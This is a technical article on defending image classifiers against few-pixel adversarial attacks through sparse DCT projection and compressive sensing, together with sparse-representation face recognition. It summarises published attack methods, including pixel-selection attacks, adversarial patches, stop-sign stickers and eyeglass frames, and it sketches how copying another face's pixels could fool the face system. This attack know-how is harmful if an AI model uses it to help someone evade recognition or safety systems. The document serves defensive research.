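# Sparse-projection defenses against few-pixel attacks and their reduction to compressive sensing

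## Few-pixel attacks and the recovery problem

Sparse-projection defenses protect image classifiers against an attacker who changes a small number of pixels. Like image compression, they rely on most pictures being close to a sum of a few wave patterns. Damage to a few pixels looks nothing like such a sum, so the defenses try to split a damaged picture into a part built from few waves and a part that touches few pixels, then discard the pixel part and classify the rest. This splitting is a problem in compressive sensing, a branch of signal processing that developed in the mid-2000s. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) presents the best-known version of the defense. It proves a bound on how far the repaired picture can be from the clean one when an attacker can change only a fixed number of pixels, and it tests the method on images of digits, clothes and everyday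 objects.

### A budget of pixels

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although it still resembles the original. In a targeted attack, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) define it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker starts with a valid image x and a wrong label, and looks for an image x′ that is close to x under some measure of distance and that the classifier assigns to that label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label is enough.

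The form of an attack depends heavily on the choice of distance. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two images, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Attacks under either measure are usually dense, meaning that they may change every pixel as long as the changes stay small. Carlini and Wagner could give photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, any label by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small to see.

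The ℓ0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ by any amount. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of t can set up to t pixels to any value. In colour images, a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values changes. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. A dense attacker searches a small ball around x. A one-pixel attacker searches the n lines through x parallel to the axes, out to the edge of the space, and a two-pixel attacker searches planes.

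This region is hard to search, partly because it is not convex, as Zhong and Liu (2024) note in *Sparse-PGD*. The average of two images that each differ from x in t pixels may differ from x in 2t pixels, which exceeds the budget. Projected gradient descent, the standard dense attack, repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and then returns to the nearest permitted point, and it tends to get stuck on a region of this shape. Gradients are also a poor guide to large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the gradient's prediction for altering one more pixel with the actual effect, and reports a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine models trained on small colour photographs. Attackers have therefore needed special methods, and current evaluations run several of the newer ones together because each fails in different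 cases.

### How attackers choose the pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) chooses pixels greedily. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute the network's Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how fast each label's output changes as each pixel brightens. A pixel scores zero unless brightening it raises the target label's output and lowers the total output for all other labels. If it does both, its score is the product of those two rates, ignoring sign. The attack sets the best-scoring pixels to full brightness, recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes or the budget runs out.

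In practice, Papernot and colleagues score pixels in pairs because very few single pixels pass both conditions. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but narrowly fails because its derivatives for the other labels total +0.1. A second pixel, with values of −0.5 and −6, also fails. Adding the two pixels' values gives 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the attack reached its target label 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

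Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the other direction, starting with every pixel available and removing them one at a time. It first runs a dense ℓ2 attack. It then estimates how much each pixel contributed by multiplying the dense attack's change δᵢ by gᵢ, the gradient of the attack's objective at the altered image. It resets the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value, freezes it, and reruns the dense attack on the remaining pixels. When the dense attack fails, the ℓ0 attack returns the last set of pixels that worked. This set is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, but it is much smaller than JSMA's. On MNIST with a randomly chosen target label, it averaged 16 pixels, against 45 and 56 for two variants of JSMA. The attack also scales to an ImageNet classifier with inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, where altering 48 pixels on average was enough to cause some error and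 410 to produce a randomly chosen label. JSMA's search over pairs would have taken about 2³⁶ operations per step on these inputs.

Both attacks need access to the network's internals, whereas the one-pixel attack needs only the probabilities the network returns. Su and colleagues write each candidate attack as five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and improve a population of 400 candidates by differential evolution. Each round makes 400 new candidates by combining randomly chosen old ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it does better. After at most 100 rounds, changing one pixel had produced a wrong label for 68.36% of the images they tried from one version of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs. That figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because this version contains images that had already been blurred, clipped or sprinkled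 with bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10, under a more restricted attack, the rate was between 22.60% and 35.20% depending on the network. For ImageNet photographs it was 16.04%.

An adversarial patch removes the need to choose pixels for each image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) train a single printable disc by maximizing the average log-probability of the target label over many photographs, with the disc rotated, rescaled and placed at random in each. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which scene the patch will appear in. In their demonstration, a network labels a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labels it "toaster" with 99% confidence when the patch is placed beside the banana. Bafna and colleagues found that the patch needs a diameter of about 80 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, so it covers roughly 5,000 pixels, or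 a tenth of the picture. Measured by t, this attack is far larger than the others, and its pixels all lie together.

### Stickers on signs and faces

The patch also shows why few-pixel attacks are worth studying even though dense attacks are harder to see. An attacker who can't edit the camera's output can still easily put an object, such as a sticker, in front of the camera. Making a faint change to every pixel that way is difficult, because the attacker doesn't control the background and the camera may not register the change.

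Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti. They first computed an attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours concentrated changes, then recomputed it with stickers confined to the areas where the changes were concentrated. They optimized over photographs from many distances and angles, and penalized colours that a printer can't reproduce. Their classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the stationary test images and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the team had built the classifiers themselves, knew their weights, and cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, targeted success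 against the same classifier averaged 70%.

Face recognition is the other common example. For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames and wore them. Three of the researchers escaped recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. One wearer passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, but another passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

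It is less clear how far such results carry over to commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than the academic results suggested, probably in part because commercial systems commonly memorize signs by location. For faces, the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) notes that flat accessories such as printed frames are less effective against commercial systems and that anti-spoofing checks can detect them.

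A defense proven to withstand every possible change to t pixels also withstands every sticker that covers t pixels or fewer. A sticker is a weaker attack than an arbitrary change to the same pixels because it has to survive printing, lighting and changes of angle. The remaining question is whether t can be large enough to cover a sticker.

### Pictures as sums of waves

The defense needs a property that clean images have and damaged ones lack, and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) provides one. The DCT rewrites an image of n pixels as a sum of n fixed wave patterns, each the product of a horizontal cosine and a vertical one. The first pattern is flat, and the rest range from broad shading to fine checks. If x is the image as a list of n numbers and F is the n × n matrix of the transform, then x̂ = Fx is the list of coefficients, one per pattern. The inverse F⁻¹ turns coefficients back into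 pixels. F is orthonormal, so it preserves Euclidean length: ‖x̂‖ = ‖x‖.

A list of numbers is k-sparse if at most k of them are nonzero. The coefficients of real images are almost never exactly sparse, but most of them are small. Bafna and colleagues call a coefficient vector x̂ approximately sparse if its tail has norm at most ε‖x̂‖ for some small ε. The tail is the vector left after setting the k entries largest in magnitude to zero. For the coefficients (−9, 5, 1, 0) and k = 2, the tail is (0, 0, 1, 0), and ε is about 0.1.

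JPEG compression depends on this sparsity. It cuts a photograph into small blocks, applies the DCT to each, and stores the coefficients so coarsely that most of the small ones become zero. Sparse projection is a simpler version of the same operation. It computes x̂, keeps the k largest entries, sets the others to zero and transforms back. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 of 784 coefficients for MNIST and 35 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Networks trained on the projected images lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Larger photographs are less sparse as a whole, but their small blocks are still sparse, which is presumably one reason JPEG works in blocks.

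Projecting an image onto its largest DCT coefficients does not necessarily remove a few-pixel attack. For example, a flat grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, each of brightness 0.5, has exactly one nonzero DCT coefficient, equal to 14, so k = 1 describes it perfectly. Adding an amount a to one pixel near a corner increases this flat coefficient by a/28 and changes almost every other coefficient from zero to a value of up to about a/14. With a = 1,000, the flat coefficient is about 50 and the largest of the others is about 71. Projection to one coefficient then keeps a wave that was not in the original image and discards the grey.

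Bafna and colleagues make this argument in general terms: a single pixel of extreme magnitude spreads into the top coefficients, and the projected image ends up far from the original. But a valid image has no pixel of brightness 1,000. With brightness confined to the range from 0 to 1, one pixel of a 28 × 28 image can move any DCT coefficient by at most 1/14, and in the grey example projection would remove the damage almost completely. Thirty pixels, however, can move a single coefficient by up to 30/14, or about 2.1, and an attacker who knows the network will pick pixels whose effects add up in the coefficients where they do harm. The quality of the repair should therefore depend on how many pixels the attacker changed, not on how strongly.

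### The recovery problem

Write e for the corruption vector, the difference between the received image and the clean one. It has at most t nonzero entries, of any size and in any position. The received image is then

y = x + e = F⁻¹x̂ + e.

The defender has y, F, and some upper limit on t, and wants the k largest entries of x̂. Both terms on the right are unknown, but they enter the equation in the same way, each as a matrix times a list of numbers (for e the matrix is the identity I, which leaves a list unchanged). So one can put the two matrices side by side and the two lists end to end:

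y = [F⁻¹ I] [x̂; e].

This step completes the reduction to compressive sensing. The stacked matrix [F⁻¹ I] has n rows and 2n columns, so an MNIST digit gives 784 equations in 1,568 unknowns. Such a system has infinitely many solutions, and some are useless. For example, setting e = 0 and x̂ = Fy treats the damaged image as genuine, while setting x̂ = 0 and e = y treats the entire image as damage. Neither solution is sparse in the required way, and compressive sensing is the study of when sparsity determines the right solution.

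In its usual form the problem is to find an unknown list v from measurements y = Mv, where M has fewer rows than columns. For arbitrary v this is impossible. If v is sparse, it is often possible, and efficient algorithms exist when M has the restricted isometry property (RIP). A matrix M has this property for sparsity k and a constant δ if every k-sparse v satisfies

(1 − δ)‖v‖ ≤ ‖Mv‖ ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖.

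This means that M nearly preserves the length of every sparse list, although it must send some other lists to zero. If M has the property for sparsity 2k with δ below 1, two different k-sparse lists cannot give the same measurements. Suppose v and v′ are k-sparse and give the same measurements, so that M(v − v′) = 0. Since v − v′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, the left-hand inequality implies that it has length zero, so v = v′.

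The list multiplied by the stacked matrix has at most k nonzero entries in its first half and at most t in its second, and Bafna and colleagues require the inequality only for lists of that form. For real images, x̂ is only approximately sparse, so its tail enters the equation as a noise term, F⁻¹ times the tail. This term has the same Euclidean length as the tail, so the noise is smaller when x̂ is closer to sparse.

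### Why waves and pixels don't get confused

It remains to see why [F⁻¹ I] should have the property at all. The danger is that some combination of few waves looks like a handful of altered pixels, so that the two parts cancel and a long list produces a short y. Expanding the square gives

‖F⁻¹x̂ + e‖² = ‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖² + 2⟨F⁻¹x̂, e⟩,

where the last term is twice the overlap between the wave picture and the corruption, that is, the sum over all pixels of one times the other. If the overlap were zero, the stacked matrix would preserve length exactly.

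The overlap is small because every wave spreads over the whole image. Let c = n·max|F_ij|², a number that measures how far the largest entry of F exceeds the value it would have if all entries were equally large. It is 1 for the Fourier transform and at most 4 for the two-dimensional DCT. No wave contributes more than √(c/n) times its coefficient to any pixel. Adding up k waves, and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the sum of the k coefficients by √k‖x̂‖, one finds that no pixel of the wave picture exceeds √(ck/n)‖x̂‖. Bafna and colleagues call this an uncertainty principle: a picture with few waves can't pile its brightness onto few pixels. The corruption touches only t pixels, and the same inequality bounds the sum of its entries by √t‖e‖. Therefore

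|⟨F⁻¹x̂, e⟩| ≤ √(ckt/n)·‖x̂‖·‖e‖.

So the squared length of y stays within a factor of 1 ± √(ckt/n) of ‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖². The stacked matrix has the restricted isometry property as long as kt is small compared with n, which is a demanding condition for small images. The factor doesn't depend on the size of e. Making the altered pixels brighter increases both quantities in proportion, so it doesn't help the attacker disguise the change.

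The argument fails if the "waves" are concentrated on a few pixels. In the extreme case, F is the identity, c equals n, and the stacked matrix is [I I], so the image can't be distinguished from the attacker's changes. The argument fails just as badly if the attacker may change every pixel a little, because the attacker can then add a faint wave to the image, and the result is another image with sparse coefficients. Bafna and colleagues observe that no algorithm could solve the recovery problem well under an ℓ∞ limit, because the corrupted image doesn't contain the necessary information.

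### The three steps of the defense

With the recovery problem in hand, the defense of Bafna and colleagues is short.

1. Project every training image to its k largest DCT coefficients and train the classifier on the results.
2. When an image y arrives, solve the recovery problem for the k largest coefficients of the clean image, and transform them back into pixels. Bafna and colleagues use iterative hard thresholding, which alternates between re-estimating the waves and re-estimating the damage.
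3. Classify the repaired image.

The theory makes the first step necessary. Recovery aims only at the k largest coefficients because the tail can't be distinguished from the noise. Even if the attacker changed a single pixel, an attempt to recover all of x̂ could be wrong by about the length of the tail. The repaired image is therefore always compressed, and would differ from the training data of a network trained on uncompressed images.

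The procedure doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the pixels. JSMA, an evolutionary search and a person with a marker pen all produce some e with few nonzero entries, and the guarantee covers every such e within the budget. This was the main attraction of the approach in 2018, when new attacks were regularly breaking defenses designed around old ones. But the guarantee only bounds the distance between the repaired coefficients and the clean ones, and doesn't cover the classifier's output. Bafna and colleagues say only that a repaired image close to the original "should intuitively improve network accuracy". If the network has an adversarial example within the distance that the theorem allows, an attacker might steer the repair towards it. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and suggested starting the recovery algorithm from random values, so that an attacker couldn't predict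 the repaired image exactly. They didn't use this randomization in their experiments, on the grounds that no existing attack had been designed against their defense.

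## Face recognition with covered or corrupted pixels

About ten years before the DCT defense, *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (Wright, Yang and colleagues, 2009) used the same kind of stacked matrix to recognize people whose faces were partly hidden. Its matrix contains face photographs where the defense uses wave patterns. The system splits the received picture into a face and a corruption, then identifies the person from the photographs it used to build the face, so it needs no separate classifier.

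### From photographs to a name

The system needs several frontal, carefully aligned photographs of each person, taken under different lighting. Each photograph is a list of n pixel values and forms one column of a matrix A, with each person's columns side by side. A new photograph of someone in the collection should be close to a weighted sum of that person's columns. If w is the list of weights, one per training photograph, the clean image is x = Aw and the received image is

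y = Aw + e = [A I][w; e].

The list w should be sparse because pictures of anyone other than the person in the new photograph need no weight. In a collection of 38 people, roughly one weight in 38 is nonzero.

This assumption has some basis in physics. Images of a matte, convex object seen from a fixed position lie near a low-dimensional subspace, whatever the lighting. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011), in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, checked this on Extended Yale B, a database of 38 people photographed under controlled lighting. After they corrected for shadows and highlights, only about nine dimensions per person were significant. Shadows and highlights don't fit the subspace, but they affect limited areas, so e can absorb them as it does sunglasses. A turned head or a badly cropped picture shifts the whole face, so neither the subspace nor e describes it well.

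To find w and e, the system minimizes ‖w‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ subject to Aw + e = y, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This is basis pursuit applied to the stacked list of w and e. Minimizing the number of nonzero entries would be closer to the aim, but no efficient method for that is known. Minimizing the sum of absolute values can be written as a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

For each person i, the system then keeps only the weights wᵢ on that person's photographs Aᵢ and computes the residual ‖y − e − Aᵢwᵢ‖₂. It picks the person with the smallest residual. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.2 on two photographs of Anna and 0.1 on one of Ben. Anna's photographs reproduce the repaired face except for 0.1 times Ben's photograph, while Ben's misses nearly all of it, so the system picks Anna. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Fast ℓ1-Minimization Algorithms For Robust Face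 Recognition*, use a simpler rule and pick the person with the largest share of the total absolute weight.

If the minimization recovers the correct w, it also identifies the correct person. In the DCT defense, repairing the image correctly does not guarantee that the classifier will label it correctly.

### Noise, blocks and scarves

In 2011 Wright and colleagues published recognition rates for the data and settings of the original Yale experiments, along with the rates for ordinary least squares, which minimizes ‖y − Aw‖₂ and has no term for corruption. They corrupted either randomly scattered pixels or one contiguous block.

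| Pixels affected | Scattered: sparse method | Scattered: least squares | Block: sparse method | Block: least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.56% |
| 20% | 100% | 99.78% | 99.8% | 95.36% |
| 30% | 100% | 99.56% | 98.5% | 87.42% |
| 40% | 100% | 96.25% | 90.3% | 76.82% |
| 50% | 100% | 83.44% | 65.3% | 60.93% |
| 60% | 99.3% | 59.38% | – | – |
| 70% | 90.7% | 38.85% | – | – |
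| 80% | 37.5% | 15.89% | – | – |
| 90% | 7.1% | 8.17% | – | – |

With scattered noise in 60% of the pixels, more than 4,800 in a 96 × 84 image, the method still identified almost everyone. Yang and colleagues tested it on a larger collection of 249 people, with seven training photographs of each and smaller images of 40 × 30 pixels. They reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the pixels replaced by random values. Yi Ma, one of the inventors, told Communications of the ACM that the limit for reliable recognition was 80% corruption or occlusion, but the table doesn't support that figure for scattered noise.

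Blocks do more damage than noise, but the adjacency of their pixels alone doesn't explain this, because the method ignores pixel order. Shuffling every training and test image in the same way wouldn't change its answers. Wright and colleagues explain the difference by two breakdown points in the theory of ℓ1 minimization, a higher one for errors in random positions and a lower one below which the method corrects errors in every possible set of positions. A block is not a random set, so the higher limit doesn't apply to it. They put the breakdown for blocks at about 30% of the pixels, but a block needn't be the worst case either, so the true worst-case limit could be well below 30%.

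Real disguises gave worse results than the synthetic blocks. The AR database contains photographs of people wearing sunglasses, which cover about 30% of the image, and scarves, which cover more than 40%. The method recognized 87% of the people in sunglasses and 59.5% of those in scarves. A variant of the original system that cut the image into fixed pieces and analysed each separately raised these rates to 97.5% and 93.5%. But a fixed partition suits only some kinds of covering, and the choice of pieces was somewhat arbitrary.

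A more principled repair is to build in the assumption that corrupted pixels tend to be neighbours. *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields* (Zhou, Wagner and colleagues, 2009) does this by alternating between two steps for each person. The first fits the person's photographs to the pixels currently marked clean. The second marks pixels with large errors as corrupted, with a penalty λ whenever two neighbours get different marks. This almost completely solved the problem with pasted blocks. On Yale images partly covered by a picture of a baboon, the algorithm recognized 99.7% of faces at 70% coverage and 88.5% at 80%. On AR it recognized 99% to 100% of faces with sunglasses and 95% to 97.5% with scarves.

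Most of this gain must come from discarding suspect pixels outright and fitting each person separately, because recognition stayed high without adjacency. With λ = 0, which ignores neighbouring pixels, full-size AR images still gave 99.5% for sunglasses and 95% for scarves. Adjacency matters much more in tiny images. At 13 × 9 pixels, recognition of people in scarves was 88% with λ = 2 and 54% with λ = 0.

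Assuming that corrupted pixels are contiguous can also lower accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues covered 80% of a face with many blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, the recognition rate was 96.0% with λ = 2 but 29.7% with the strongest penalty they compared. This matters for defense because an attacker with a budget of t pixels can scatter them, and only an attacker with a sticker has to keep them together. Both the new algorithm and the original had more difficulty with photographs taken under realistic indoor and outdoor lighting. On a set of 116 people, the new algorithm recognized 81.0% of those in sunglasses and 43.6% of those in assorted disguises, against 65.6% and 37.8% for the original. On uncovered faces, it recognized 91.4%, against 99.4% for the original. These rates may be too high, because the team aligned each test image to photographs of the correct person.

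### The cross and the bouquet

The success with scattered noise was puzzling at first, because [A I] lacks the restricted isometry property that the DCT version relies on. Faces are very similar as lists of numbers. Wright and Ma (2008), in *Dense Error Correction via ℓ1-Minimization*, scaled the Yale photographs to length 1 and found that each had an inner product of at least 0.723 with the normalized average face, where 1 would mean identical. If two photographs a and b of length 1 have an inner product of 0.9 and are given the weights 1 and −1, the list of weights has length √2 ≈ 1.41, but the picture a − b has length √0.2 ≈ 0.45. A matrix with the restricted isometry property would have kept the two lengths nearly equal.

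Wright and Ma call this arrangement a cross and a bouquet. The columns of A are the bouquet, a tight bundle pointing in nearly the same direction, and the single-pixel columns of I, with their negatives, are the cross. Their theorem assumes a random model in which each column of A is a mean image μ of length 1 plus independent Gaussian noise of variance ν²/n in every pixel. No entry of μ may exceed a fixed multiple of 1/√n, so the mean image can't be concentrated on a few pixels, much as c limits the concentration of a wave. The number of photographs grows in proportion to n. The weights in w are non-negative, and at most a constant times n^(1−η) of them are nonzero, for some η > 0.

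The fraction of corrupted pixels, t/n, tends to a constant ρ, which may be any number below 1. The positions of the corrupted pixels and the signs of the errors are uniformly random, but the sizes of the errors are arbitrary. If the bouquet is tight enough, meaning that ν is below a threshold that depends on the ratio of photographs to pixels, then the probability that minimizing ‖w‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ recovers every permitted w exactly tends to 1 as n grows. In a large enough image, this method therefore corrects almost any pattern of errors, even one that affects 90% or 99% of the pixels.

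Both restrictions on w are needed. In such a tight bundle, ℓ1 minimization generally fails if the weights can have either sign. And w has to be very sparse because recovering it takes at least as many clean pixels as there are nonzero weights, and if any fraction of the pixels may be corrupted, no fixed fraction is sure to stay clean. Face recognition easily meets the sparsity condition because the number of photographs per person limits the number of nonzero weights. In Wright and Ma's simulations, recovery broke down sharply at about 60% corruption when the number of nonzero weights grew as 5% of n. With one nonzero weight, or √n of them, the correctable fraction kept rising as n went from 100 to 1,600.

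They saw the same rise with real faces, in images from 34 × 30 to 96 × 84 pixels. They made each clean face by combining seven training photographs of one person, so they knew the correct w. This also made the linear model exact, which it isn't for a new photograph. The theorem gives no figure for an image of a particular size. Wright and colleagues later noted that it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the method will correct large fractions of errors in real face data.

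### Random errors and chosen ones

The qualifier "almost any" is harmless when the corruption is noise, but an attacker who knows A can look for the exceptions.

Suppose the true image is Anna's training photograph a, and let d = b − a be the difference between Ben's photograph and hers. If the algorithm switches from a to b, the weights contribute the same amount to the objective, but the error at each pixel i changes from eᵢ to eᵢ − dᵢ. At every clean pixel, this increases the objective by |dᵢ|. At a badly corrupted pixel, it increases the objective by |dᵢ| if eᵢ and dᵢ have opposite signs and decreases it by |dᵢ| if they have the same sign.

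If the signs are random, the additions and subtractions at the corrupted pixels nearly cancel, leaving a total of about √t times a typical |dᵢ|. The clean pixels add about n − t times that amount. In an image of 8,064 pixels with 90% corruption, these totals are roughly 85 and 806 times a typical |dᵢ|, so Anna's photograph still gives the smaller total error by a wide margin. This comparison covers only one rival, but the algorithm has to rule out every possible combination of photographs at once, which is much harder. In the Yale experiment, recognition had collapsed by 90% corruption.

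An attacker wouldn't leave the signs to chance. If the attacker copies Ben's pixel values into Anna's picture, every changed pixel subtracts |dᵢ| from the cost of switching. Anna's photograph stops being the cheapest explanation as soon as

sum of |dᵢ| over changed pixels > sum of |dᵢ| over unchanged pixels.

Copying a random 60% of Ben's pixels will usually do this, even though random noise in 60% of the pixels left the recognition rate at 99.3%. An attacker can copy fewer pixels by starting where the two faces differ most. If a fifth of the pixels account for more than half of the total difference, changing that fifth is enough. None of the changed pixels has to look extreme, since they all come from a real face.

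A dark scarf can produce a similar confusion by accident. Zhou and colleagues found that for some people their algorithm could set the weights close to zero, treating the scarf as the true signal and the visible half of the face as the error. They had to add a penalty against such solutions. The face experiments described here used noise, a picture of a baboon, or worn items such as scarves as corruption. None of it was designed against the algorithm, so the recognition rates don't measure security against an attacker.

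The restricted isometry argument for the DCT covers every corruption of t pixels, but only when kt is small compared with n. The cross-and-bouquet theorem allows t to approach n, although it doesn't cover certain exceptional patterns of corruption.

### The dispute of 2011

Shi, Eriksson and colleagues (2011) argued in *Is Face Recognition Really a Compressive Sensing Problem?* that face data don't support the sparsity assumption and that compressive sensing therefore can't guarantee recovery. When they analyzed all the AR photographs together, a few dimensions accounted for much of the variation, but the rest was spread over a long tail. If the photographs fit a low-dimensional model, very little variation would remain beyond the first few dimensions. They also reported that a simple least-squares method was more accurate, more robust and much faster. To handle disguises, they extended it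 with a matrix W whose columns are blocks chosen to represent sunglasses and scarves.

Wright and colleagues replied that the first test did not check whether each person's photographs lie near a low-dimensional subspace, as their model requires. Different people can have different subspaces, so a database of 100 people may have a long tail even if every individual fits the model. The test also included covered and imperfectly aligned faces, which the model excludes from the training set.

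Their objection to the accuracy comparison was more serious. Shi and colleagues had given the sparse method 300 random combinations of the pixels and their own method all 19,800 pixels. The accuracies were about 40% and 78%, respectively. But with 300 measurements, the linear program's solution has at most 300 nonzero entries, far fewer than the number of pixels a scarf covers, so the sparse method could not describe the corruption.

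Wright and colleagues then ran the methods on the full images, with five training photographs per person and eight kinds of test image. Overall, the sparse method recognized 80%, plain least squares 68.5%, and least squares with W, the critics' better method, 77.75%. This reverses the critics' ranking, but the sparse method's lead over least squares with W comes from facial expressions, especially screaming faces, of which it recognized 88% against 59%. Over the six kinds of test image with sunglasses or scarves, least squares with W averaged 78% and the sparse method about 75%. In the smaller AR images, even plain least squares recognized 85% of people in scarves, against 59.5% for the sparse method. The critics were also right that the sparse method is slow, at least in this implementation, which took 259 seconds per image.

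The evidence favours the sparse method when the kind of corruption is unknown. W helps with coverings that its designer anticipated, but with 60% scattered noise the version with W recognized only 59.94% of faces, while the sparse method recognized 99.3%. A few-pixel attack is closer to corruption of an unknown kind, since the defender doesn't know in advance which pixels will change.

The dispute also separated two assumptions that the original system had combined, that w is sparse and that e is sparse. *Sparse representation or collaborative representation*, another challenge to the method, questioned the first assumption and credited the method's success to using everyone's photographs together rather than to sparse weights. The reply by Wright and colleagues is compatible with much of this. They attribute the robustness to the term ‖e‖₁ and accept that the penalty on w matters less, and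 may be unnecessary, when A has fewer columns than rows. The Yale experiments had roughly 700 photographs and 8,064 pixels, so no choice of weights can reproduce most images exactly.

The first assumption is harder to drop in the DCT defense. F⁻¹ has as many columns as rows, so without a limit on the number of waves, some combination of them would fit any image exactly, with e = 0.

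## The robust sparse Fourier transform: algorithm and proof

The DCT defense limits the number of waves. The face recognition system penalizes a sum of absolute values, which encourages small numbers of weights and errors but does not cap them. The algorithm of Bafna and colleagues keeps at most k waves and t changed pixels, with both limits fixed in advance. They call it an ℓ0-robust sparse Fourier transform. It is sparse because it returns only k coefficients, and robust because those coefficients should be nearly right even after an attacker has changed t pixels. "Fourier" here means a family of wave-like transforms that includes the DCT.

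### The algorithm

Write Hₖ for the operation that keeps the k entries of a list that are largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) starts with two blank guesses, x̂⁽¹⁾ = 0 for the coefficients and e⁽¹⁾ = 0 for the corruption, and then repeats two lines:

x̂⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Hₖ(F(y − e⁽ⁱ⁾))

e⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Hₜ(y − F⁻¹x̂⁽ⁱ⁾)

The coefficient line subtracts the current estimate of the corruption from the received image, transforms the result, and keeps the k largest coefficients. If the estimate were perfect, this would be an ordinary sparse projection of the clean image. The pixel line converts the current coefficients back into an image, subtracts it from the received image, and keeps the t largest differences. This assumes that the attacker changed the pixels that the coefficients fit worst. Both lines use the estimates from the previous round. After T rounds, the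 algorithm returns the coefficients and discards the corruption estimate.

Each round takes little compute because it needs only one forward transform, one inverse transform and two partial sorts. The defender must choose k, which also determines how the classifier's training images look, and t, which is a guess at how many pixels the attacker will change. If the guess is too high, the theory still applies, because it only requires that the attacker change at most t pixels.

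### Sixteen pixels

Suppose an image has 16 pixels and we use a Hadamard basis, whose 16 waves take only the values +1/4 and −1/4. The clean image has a coefficient of 16 on the first wave, which is flat, and zero on the rest, so every pixel is 4. The attacker raises one pixel from 4 to 104. The defender sets k = t = 1.

The flat coefficient of any picture in this basis is a quarter of the sum of its pixels. Plain projection therefore gives (60 + 104)/4 = 41, and the resulting picture has a brightness of 10.25 everywhere instead of 4. The first round of IHT gives the same answer because the corruption estimate is still zero, but later rounds improve on it.

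| Round | Corruption estimate subtracted | Changed pixel after subtraction | Flat coefficient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 104 | 41 | +25 |
| 2 | 104 | 0 | 15 | −1 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 10.25 | 17.56 | +1.56 |
| 4 | 100.25 | 3.75 | 15.94 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 99.61 | 4.39 | 16.10 | +0.10 |

In round 2 the algorithm subtracts 104 from the changed pixel, because that is how much brighter the pixel is in the received image than in a blank picture. This is 4 too much, and it leaves a black pixel in an otherwise correct image. In round 3 it subtracts 93.75, the difference between 104 and the pixel's brightness in the over-bright picture from round 1. Each subtraction in effect repaints the changed pixel with the brightness given by the estimate from two rounds earlier. An error in the coefficient is divided by four when it reaches the pixel and by four again when it returns to the coefficient.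 The coefficient's error therefore shrinks sixteenfold every two rounds, from 25 to 1.56 to 0.10 in the odd rounds and from 1 to 0.06 in the even ones.

The strength of the attack hardly matters. If the attacker adds 1,000 instead of 100, the flat wave's coefficient is 266, 31.63 and 16.98 in the odd rounds, and still 15 and 15.94 in the even rounds. Subtracting 100 does more damage at first. The flat coefficient of the received image falls to −9 and every other wave has a coefficient of 25 or −25, so the first round keeps a wave that wasn't in the original image. But the changed pixel still differs from this wrong picture far more than any other pixel does. The algorithm subtracts that difference, returns to the flat wave with a coefficient of 13.44 in round 3, and reaches 15.84 in round 5.

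### Where the algorithm comes from

The general method is older. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, analysed it for the standard problem of recovering a sparse list v from measurements y = Mv plus noise. Their update is

v ← H(v + Mᵀ(y − Mv)),

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M and H keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. The difference y − Mv is the part of the measurements that the current estimate fails to explain, and Mᵀ translates it back into a correction to v.

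Substituting the stacked matrix M = [F⁻¹ I] into this update gives the two lines of the defense. Since F is orthonormal, the transpose of F⁻¹ is F. The corrected coefficients are therefore x̂ + F(y − F⁻¹x̂ − e) = F(y − e), and the corrected corruption is e + (y − F⁻¹x̂ − e) = y − F⁻¹x̂.

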